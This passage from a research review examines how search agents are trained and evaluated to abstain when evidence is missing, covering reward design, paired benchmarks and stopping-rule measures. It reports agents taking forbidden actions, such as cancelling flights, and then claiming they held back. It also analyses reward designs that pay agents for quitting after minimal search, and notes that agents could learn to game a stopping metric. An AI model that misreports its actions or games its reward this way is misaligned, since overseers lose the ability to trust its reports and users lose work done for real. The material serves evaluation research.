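ECHOSPEC begins with a warm start. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, produces the trajectories to imitate, with the help of a hint naming the articles that lead to the answer. Yang and colleagues keep a trajectory only if it meets three conditions:

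- It retrieves the primary passage and answers correctly or, if the evidence is deleted, abstains after at least three searches.
- It searches for a hinted article only after the question or an earlier result has mentioned that article.
- Its reasoning never mentions the hint.

They then remove the hint, so the model learns from what looks like an unaided search. Only 246 of the 3,582 trajectories they kept came from questions whose evidence had been deleted.

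The second stage is reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is deleted | 1 |
| Correct answer, primary passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Any other answer | −0.1 |

The retrieval bonus described earlier adds 0.3 for the primary passage and up to 0.15 for the bridge articles. To confirm that it doesn't affect the final choice between answering and abstaining, let B be the bonus, p the probability that the answer is right, and g the reward for a correct answer, which is 1 with the primary passage and 0.25 without it. If the question has an answer, the average rewards are

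answering: p × g − (1 − p) × 0.1 + B

abstaining: 0 + B

The bonus B cancels when we compare answering with abstaining, so answering is better if p > 0.1/(g + 0.1). This threshold is 9% if the agent has retrieved the primary passage and 29% if it hasn't.

The agent doesn't know whether the question has an answer. About one training run in eight uses a corpus with the evidence deleted. If an agent hasn't found the primary passage and puts the chance of deletion at one in eight, it should answer only if it would be right at least 73% of the time when the evidence exists. If it puts the chance above about 19%, it should always abstain. The agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to abstain after a failed search than the 29% threshold implies.

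The reward does not require the agent to search well before abstaining. The minimum of three searches applies only to the warm-start examples. During reinforcement learning, an agent that abstains on a question whose evidence was deleted earns 1 whether it has run one query or four. Finding the bridge articles adds at most 0.15, so an agent that abstains after one query still earns at least 87% of the maximum.

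The main deterrent to quitting is that the agent also faces the same question with the evidence in place, and it can't tell which version it has until it searches. When the evidence is present, abstaining immediately earns nothing, while finding the passage and answering correctly can earn 1.45. This is an advantage of training on pairs, but it gives little protection on questions where the agent rarely finds the evidence even when it is present.

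### What the training changed

After training with ECHOSPEC, the two main models differed greatly in how well they detected missing evidence.

| Agent | Abstains with evidence in place | Abstains with evidence deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* agent, told it may abstain | 30.2% | 36.6% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ECHOSPEC | 27.8% | 37.6% | 9.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ECHOSPEC | 25.0% | 52.5% | 27.5 points |

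The Llama result, from a single run, is a substantial improvement on the 5 to 10 points in the original audit. The Qwen result, an average of three runs, is still within that range. Qwen became better at searching, and its accuracy with the evidence in place rose from about 18% to 27%. But it still answered 62% of the deleted-evidence questions, so training did not bring it close to the policy that would earn the most reward.

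ECHOSPEC avoided the loss of abstention that exact-match training causes. Yang and colleagues found that versions trained on the same questions with an exact-match reward abstained on only 1.4% (Qwen) and 2.8% (Llama) of the deleted-evidence questions. On seven ordinary question sets, the exact-match version of Llama was wrong on 80.4% of the questions on which the ECHOSPEC version abstained. It got the other fifth right, so the ECHOSPEC version abstained on some questions that a similar model could answer.

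In one test, the agents were asked for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname with the evidence deleted. The ECHOSPEC agent searched for his name, biography and nickname before abstaining. The Search-R1 agent sent three versions of the same query, then hedged without clearly abstaining, and the exact-match agent invented a nickname.

The ablations remove one part of the method at a time to show which parts matter for Qwen. The middle column gives the share of originally correct answers that changed to the false answer after the researchers added eight echoes of it. Precision is the average over the seven ordinary question sets.

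| Version | Abstains with evidence deleted | Switches to false answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.6% | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Warm start only | 33.1% | 47.2% | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5% | 69.4% | 42.4% |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 20.6% | 29.3% | 42.3% |
| Full reward without the primary passage | 39.6% | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| No retrieval bonus | 40.7% | 29.1% | 49.7% |

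The penalty has the largest effect on abstention, and the warm start has the largest effect on resistance to echoes. Removing the retrieval bonus made little difference here. The bonus helped more when the 7B model had to produce its own warm-start examples, cutting switching from 56.0% to 51.5%. But Yang and colleagues report the ablations' abstention rates only for tests with the evidence deleted, so we can't tell whether the penalty helps the model detect gaps or just makes it abstain more readily.

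Forcing an untrained agent to search more did not replace this training. When Qwen2.5-7B was told to verify its answer and was required to search at least three times, it retrieved the primary passage in 27.5% of runs with eight echoes, up from 10.6% with the instructions alone. It still switched to the false answer 54.1% of the time, and it abstained slightly less often when the evidence was deleted (32.1%, down from 34.7%).

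### Agents that act as well as search

Researchers can also use paired tests on agents that book travel, manage files or send payments. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two versions of a task differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should act in one version and abstain in the other. One task asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version that calls for abstention, the year is 2024 in the file's metadata but 2025 in the official registry.

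The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero. An agent that acts with probability a regardless of the version gets both right with probability a × (1 − a), which is at most 25%.

Across 17 models, paired accuracy averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and correctly abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and correctly abstained on 79.0%. Either rate alone would show a large gap between two models with nearly equal paired accuracy.

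On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. They therefore abstained on at most 19.4% of the tasks they should have done, so their abstention rates on the two kinds of task differed by at least 39.7 points on average. This difference is much larger than in the Wikipedia audit, but many of these tasks contain a visible sign that something is wrong, whereas a search agent usually has to infer from failed searches that evidence is missing. In their study of over-searching, Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained evidence for abstaining.

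Agents often fail to abstain even after they see the problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen it in a tool result. More searching would not have helped in those cases.

*AgentAbstain* checks the log of actions as well as the final message. In 115 (2.6%) of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. The combined check rejected 98 of the 115 runs. It would not catch an agent that searched too little, because it tests for forbidden actions, not adequate effort.

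Scoring the two versions of a question together could reduce the reward for premature abstention in training. A designer could credit an abstention on the version with the evidence deleted only if the agent also answers the intact version correctly in some of its attempts. An agent that always quits after one query would then earn nothing on either version of a question that needs two queries. The rule would also withhold credit from careful abstentions on questions the agent can't yet solve, which is another reason to teach the agent to search first.

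### Memory and the open web

A model can still remember a fact after the supporting passage is deleted from the corpus. Fan and colleagues found that, without any tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of questions from the difficult BrowseComp benchmark in at least one of four attempts. Six models averaged 26.1%. When the models could search a corpus from which the researchers had removed the supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. Searching evidently led the models away from answers they could have remembered, but they still answered some questions correctly. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), two search methods still answered about 10% of questions correctly after the researchers removed the supporting passages.

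When the evidence has been deleted, a paired test counts a correct answer from memory as a failure to abstain. That is reasonable if the user wants answers supported by the corpus. But the ECHOSPEC reward deducts 0.1 for such an answer, the same as for an invented one. Training could therefore teach the agent to withhold correct answers, when it might be better to give them and say that the search did not confirm them.

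Researchers can reduce the model's reliance on memory by excluding questions it answers without tools, or by using facts too recent for it to have learned. Fan and colleagues built a set of 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days, and every model they tested answered fewer than 2% of them without searching. But these questions use the live web, where researchers can't remove the evidence. With a frozen collection of recent pages, they could test the model with and without the evidence, and it would get little help from memory.

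The models that researchers have trained also differ from the agents people use. Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one fixed copy of Wikipedia, with questions whose supporting articles they already knew. Their agents kept most of their resistance to echoes with two other search engines, but both engines searched the same Wikipedia text. *AgentAbstain* tests much stronger models, but only in simulated environments and without training them.

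On the open web, a fact may appear on thousands of pages, in several languages, or in a database the researchers never checked. Fischer and colleagues turned off web access for their paired test because their agents could otherwise have found the removed papers elsewhere. Researchers could filter known pages out of the search results, but an abstention would be correct only if they had blocked every other source of the answer.

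## What telling an agent its search budget can and cannot show

Researchers can't delete evidence from the open web, so a grader there needs other clues to whether an agent abstained because the evidence was missing. One clue is how much of its search budget the agent left unused. Using this clue is fair only if the agent knew its budget, so many designs tell the agent how many search calls it has, which is called budget conditioning. Some prompts give only the total at the start, while others also show how many calls are left after each search. Designers can also train an agent under many different budgets.

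### Why an unspent budget looks suspicious

A competent searcher's chance of finding the answer can't fall as the number of remaining calls grows, so an abstention with many calls left is more likely to be premature. Suppose the evidence exists and each new query has an independent 20% chance of finding it. With b calls left, the chance of finding it is

1 − 0.8ᵇ

The chance of finding the answer in the remaining calls is 20% with one call left, 49% with three, 59% with four and 89% with ten, so abstaining is premature with four or more left. "Not found" is therefore more suspect after two calls out of 20 than after 19.

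The argument also suggests testing an abstention by giving the agent the same question with a larger search budget. If the evidence doesn't exist, extra calls can't find it, so the agent should still abstain. But the results can be hard to interpret.

| With 5 calls | With 20 calls | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains after 5 | Abstains after 18 | A genuine gap, or 18 bad queries |
| Abstains after 1 | Abstains after 1 | Early proof of a gap, or a habit of quitting |
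| Abstains after 5 | Answers correctly after 8 | The answer took more calls than the smaller budget allowed |
| Abstains after 2 | Answers correctly after 4 | Premature abstention under the smaller budget, or a lucky second run |

An agent that always quits after one call passes this test perfectly. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also found that correct abstentions became rarer as they allowed more searches, so a larger search budget can lead an agent to replace an abstention with a wrong answer.

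### Agents that ignore a larger budget

The test also assumes that an agent will use extra calls if it has them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard agent often doesn't. The agents in the study could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit on each. On the English BrowseComp, a standard agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 difficult questions in Chinese, it answered 30.7% correctly at every budget of 30 or more.

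None of the runs with a budget of 100 searches reached the limit, whether the output was right or wrong, so unspent budget can't show which runs stopped when they shouldn't have. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the agent stopped because it believed it had a sufficient answer or was stuck, but they don't say how often it abstained.

Their remedy, Budget Tracker, gives the agent a short guide at the start and a count of used and remaining calls after each result. The guide recommends three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query once it drops below 30%. If the agent is still uncertain when it runs out of calls, it should output "None". Across three models and three benchmarks, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points at a budget of 100. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the tracker and a budget of 10, about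 the same as the standard agent's 12.6% with 100.

A more elaborate system, BATS, also plans its search and checks each proposed answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 29.8% with a budget of 3 to 37.4% with 200, so a larger budget can help an agent equipped to use it. The planning and checking may account for much of this gain.

These results provide little information about how agents handle questions with no findable answer, because every question in the benchmark has an answer and "None" counts as wrong. BATS's instructions for checking answers state that an answer is believed to exist, and its instructions for choosing a final answer rule out "None". These instructions suit the benchmark, but they would encourage an agent to keep looking for evidence that isn't there.

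Designers can also let software, instead of the model, decide when to stop searching. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores each possible action by its estimated value per unit of budget. The software can discourage premature answers and require a minimum number of searches on questions that combine several facts. The number of unspent calls then reflects the software's rules at least as much as the model's judgment.

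### Paying for calls left unspent

Searches take time and money, so designers may want an agent to leave some of its search budget unused. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent called AnySearch to work under any search budget, using GRPO in two phases. In the first 100 steps, the budget falls from five searches to one, with 20 steps at each level. The agent sees how many searches it has used and how many it has left, and must consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. For the remaining 400 steps, it sees only the total budget at the start, as it would in normal use. This second phase concentrates on the budgets where accuracy is lowest, and by step 150, about 30% of the questions have a budget of one search and 12% have a budget of five.

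A correct answer earns 0.5 plus a bonus for unspent searches. With budget B and u searches used, the bonus is

0.3 × g × (B − u)/B × (1 − (u − uₘᵢₙ)/(uₘₐₓ − uₘᵢₙ))

where g is the share of attempts in the group that are correct, and uₘᵢₙ and uₘₐₓ are the fewest and most searches among the correct attempts. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A wrong answer earns no bonus, however few searches it took. Because of g, the bonus is also smaller on questions the agent often gets wrong, where it may need to search more.

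Sun and colleagues tested whether the bonus made the agent stop too soon by training a version without it and comparing the two on about 12,600 questions, with a budget of five searches. AnySearch, the version with the bonus, missed 77 questions that the other version got right, and had searches left on only 41 of them. It correctly answered 417 that the other version missed.

Going by the paper's figures, AnySearch used about 1.1 searches per question, compared with 1.5 for the version without the bonus. AnySearch got about 62% of the questions wrong, so even its wrong answers took fewer than two searches on average. It left most of its search budget unused whether its answers were right or wrong.

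AnySearch does not reward abstaining. Suppose a designer adds questions whose evidence has been deleted, counts abstentions on them as correct and keeps the rest of the reward formula. Suppose also that five attempts at one of these questions all end in abstention, after 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 searches.

| Searches before abstaining | Bonus | Answer reward plus bonus | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
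| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +1.57 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | +0.62 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.61 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.08 |

All five attempts end with the same output, but the one that never searched gets the highest reward, and training makes the two most thorough ones less likely. Including the same questions with their evidence intact, as ECHOSPEC does, would limit this effect, but mainly on questions the agent can often solve. Rewarding abstentions for the number of calls made would encourage unnecessary calls, so it is safer to exclude abstentions from the bonus.

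Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, show that penalizing searches can reduce accuracy even without a reward for abstaining. When they applied a fixed penalty to search calls, the agent searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the need to search changes during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

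SAAS therefore has the model attempt each question both with and without search. If at least two attempts without search are right, SAAS treats the question as not needing search and penalizes every search. If none of them is right but an attempt with search succeeds, it penalizes only the searches beyond the fewest used by any correct attempt. In all other cases it applies no penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't avoid a loss by failing more quickly.

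Training also has two stages. The agent first earns only an F1 reward, and the penalty begins once validation performance stops improving. In the second stage, the average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and then held steady. When Tang and colleagues removed the staging, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% and its average number of searches fell from 1.13 to 0.95. Like BAPO's delayed abstention reward, the staging lets the agent learn to search before it can gain by not searching.

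### Agents that keep querying a failed source

The number of calls an agent makes would be more informative if the agent stopped because of what it had found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests whether agents stop for this reason when their search tool fails. Each two-step question had its own ten paragraphs to search, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent had a budget of eight actions, including its final answer. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions. Depending on the condition, the tool failed throughout, failed only for the first one, two or three results, failed from the third result onward, or worked normally. Because the tool recovered in some conditions but not in others, neither stopping at the first useless result nor always persisting was the best policy.

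After each result, the agent was asked on a separate copy of the conversation whether that result was useful or useless. The models called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't dismissing everything. Qwen2.5-7B called such a paragraph useful only 57% of the time.

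Most of the agents kept searching anyway. After five useless judgments in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only one of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one of 284. When the researchers forced Haiku to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, evidently from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, answering 69 of 100 questions when the source failed throughout.

The models also did not always predict that further searching would help. Llama-3.1-8B reported at 595 decision points that answering immediately was more likely to succeed than searching further, but it answered at only 32 of them.

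In these experiments, agents stopped by answering, often from memory, and the instructions did not mention abstention. Their mistake was therefore searching for too long rather than quitting early. But it shows that an agent can correctly judge that a source is useless without using that judgment to decide when to stop.

The researchers then told the agents their budget and showed them how many actions they had left. They also warned them that an unanswered question would count as wrong and said they could answer from memory. The three smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, now answered much more often, but on a failing source 51–79% of their answers came at the last possible action. The next table shows the results on that source when the researchers doubled the stated budget from 8 actions to 16.

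| Model | Median action at which it answered | Average tool calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

The smaller models made about twice as many calls to a source they had already judged useless, and did no better. A grader that treats a spent budget as proof of diligence would have rated these runs highly. Waiting for the deadline can be reasonable when extra calls carry no penalty, since the source might recover. But a fully spent budget may show only that the agent knew the deadline.

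### Separating the evidence from the clock

Checking whether agents stop more often after four or five useless results than after one or two doesn't show whether they stop because of the evidence. When a source fails from the start, useless results accumulate as time passes. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this measure, even though it ignored the evidence.

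The researchers therefore use a time-matched contrast, which compares decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs and judged them as follows:

- **Run A:** useless, useless, useless, useless, useless
- **Run B:** useless, useless, useful, useless, useless

The same amount of time has passed in both runs, and the last result was useless in both. But the current streak of useless results is five in run A and only two in run B. The contrast is

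Δ = P(stop, given that every result so far was judged useless) − P(stop, given that the latest was judged useless but an earlier one useful)

The researchers combine this difference over decisions made after three to six results. They leave out the final action because it is the agent's last chance to answer.

An agent that always answers at its sixth action stops in both runs, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for an agent that waits for the deadline, because it stops in neither run. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row stops only in run A, and a simulated agent of this kind scored +0.38 over all steps. A negative value means the agent stops more often in runs like B. That can be reasonable, because the earlier useful result may have supplied the answer.

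| Model | No added instructions | Budget stated | Stopping rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.33 |

When told its budget, Qwen3-32B usually answered around its sixth action. Its contrast of zero suggests that it was mostly responding to time, although the timing alone could look like a response to the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, scoring +0.12 on a version of the contrast based on when the source actually failed.

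The last column shows the effect of a stopping rule enforced by software. Once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, it can only answer. This guarantees a positive contrast, but average success across the six conditions also rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. Doubling the budget did not change the open models' median stopping points. Stating the same rule in the prompt was much less effective. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08, while the other two models' contrasts stayed negative.

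The rule can also stop an agent too soon. When the source recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7%. If the rule had required the agent to abstain instead of answer, many of these stops would have been premature abstentions, even though the agent had judged every result correctly. The right threshold depends on how often sources recover, which is hard to know on the open web.

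When a source fails, an agent may do better to try another one. In a further test, the agents also had a backup search tool that always worked, but the instructions described it as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama's success rate from 5.0% to 22.3%. An effort check could likewise require an agent to try a second source before it abstains.

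### Applying the contrast to abstentions

To adapt the contrast, researchers could give agents the option to abstain and measure how often they abstain instead of how often they answer. An agent would score zero if it quit after four calls whatever it found, or if it padded its search until the last call. It would score above zero if it abstained because its searches kept failing.

An earlier useful result can distort this comparison. In the original experiments, it could give the agent a reason to answer, which lowers the contrast. When the experiment measures abstentions, it gives the agent a reason not to stop, which raises the contrast even if the agent ignores the length of the losing streak. Researchers could avoid this by comparing runs with the same number of useful results in different places. For example, the only useful result out of six might come second in one run and fourth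 in another, leaving losing streaks of four and two. If the agent abstains more often in runs like the first, the longer streak is a more likely reason.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* includes a condition that would suit such a test. The researchers removed the sentences containing the necessary facts from each question's pages and left the rest, so the search results stayed on topic. The four open models called these pages useless 76–97% of the time. After five useless judgments in a row, they answered on 5–21% of questions, depending on the model. Researchers could allow abstention and run each question with and without the removed sentences, under two budgets and with a stated price per call. An agent that stops because of the evidence should abstain at about the same point under both budgets, and much less often when the sentences are present.

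Even a high contrast would not show that the search was adequate. An agent could score well by sending the same bad query five times, correctly calling each result useless and then abstaining, so the grader would still have to check the queries. If training rewarded a high contrast, the agent could also learn to call results useless shortly before quitting. Researchers could prevent this by using the version of the contrast that depends on when they made the source fail rather than on the agent's judgments.
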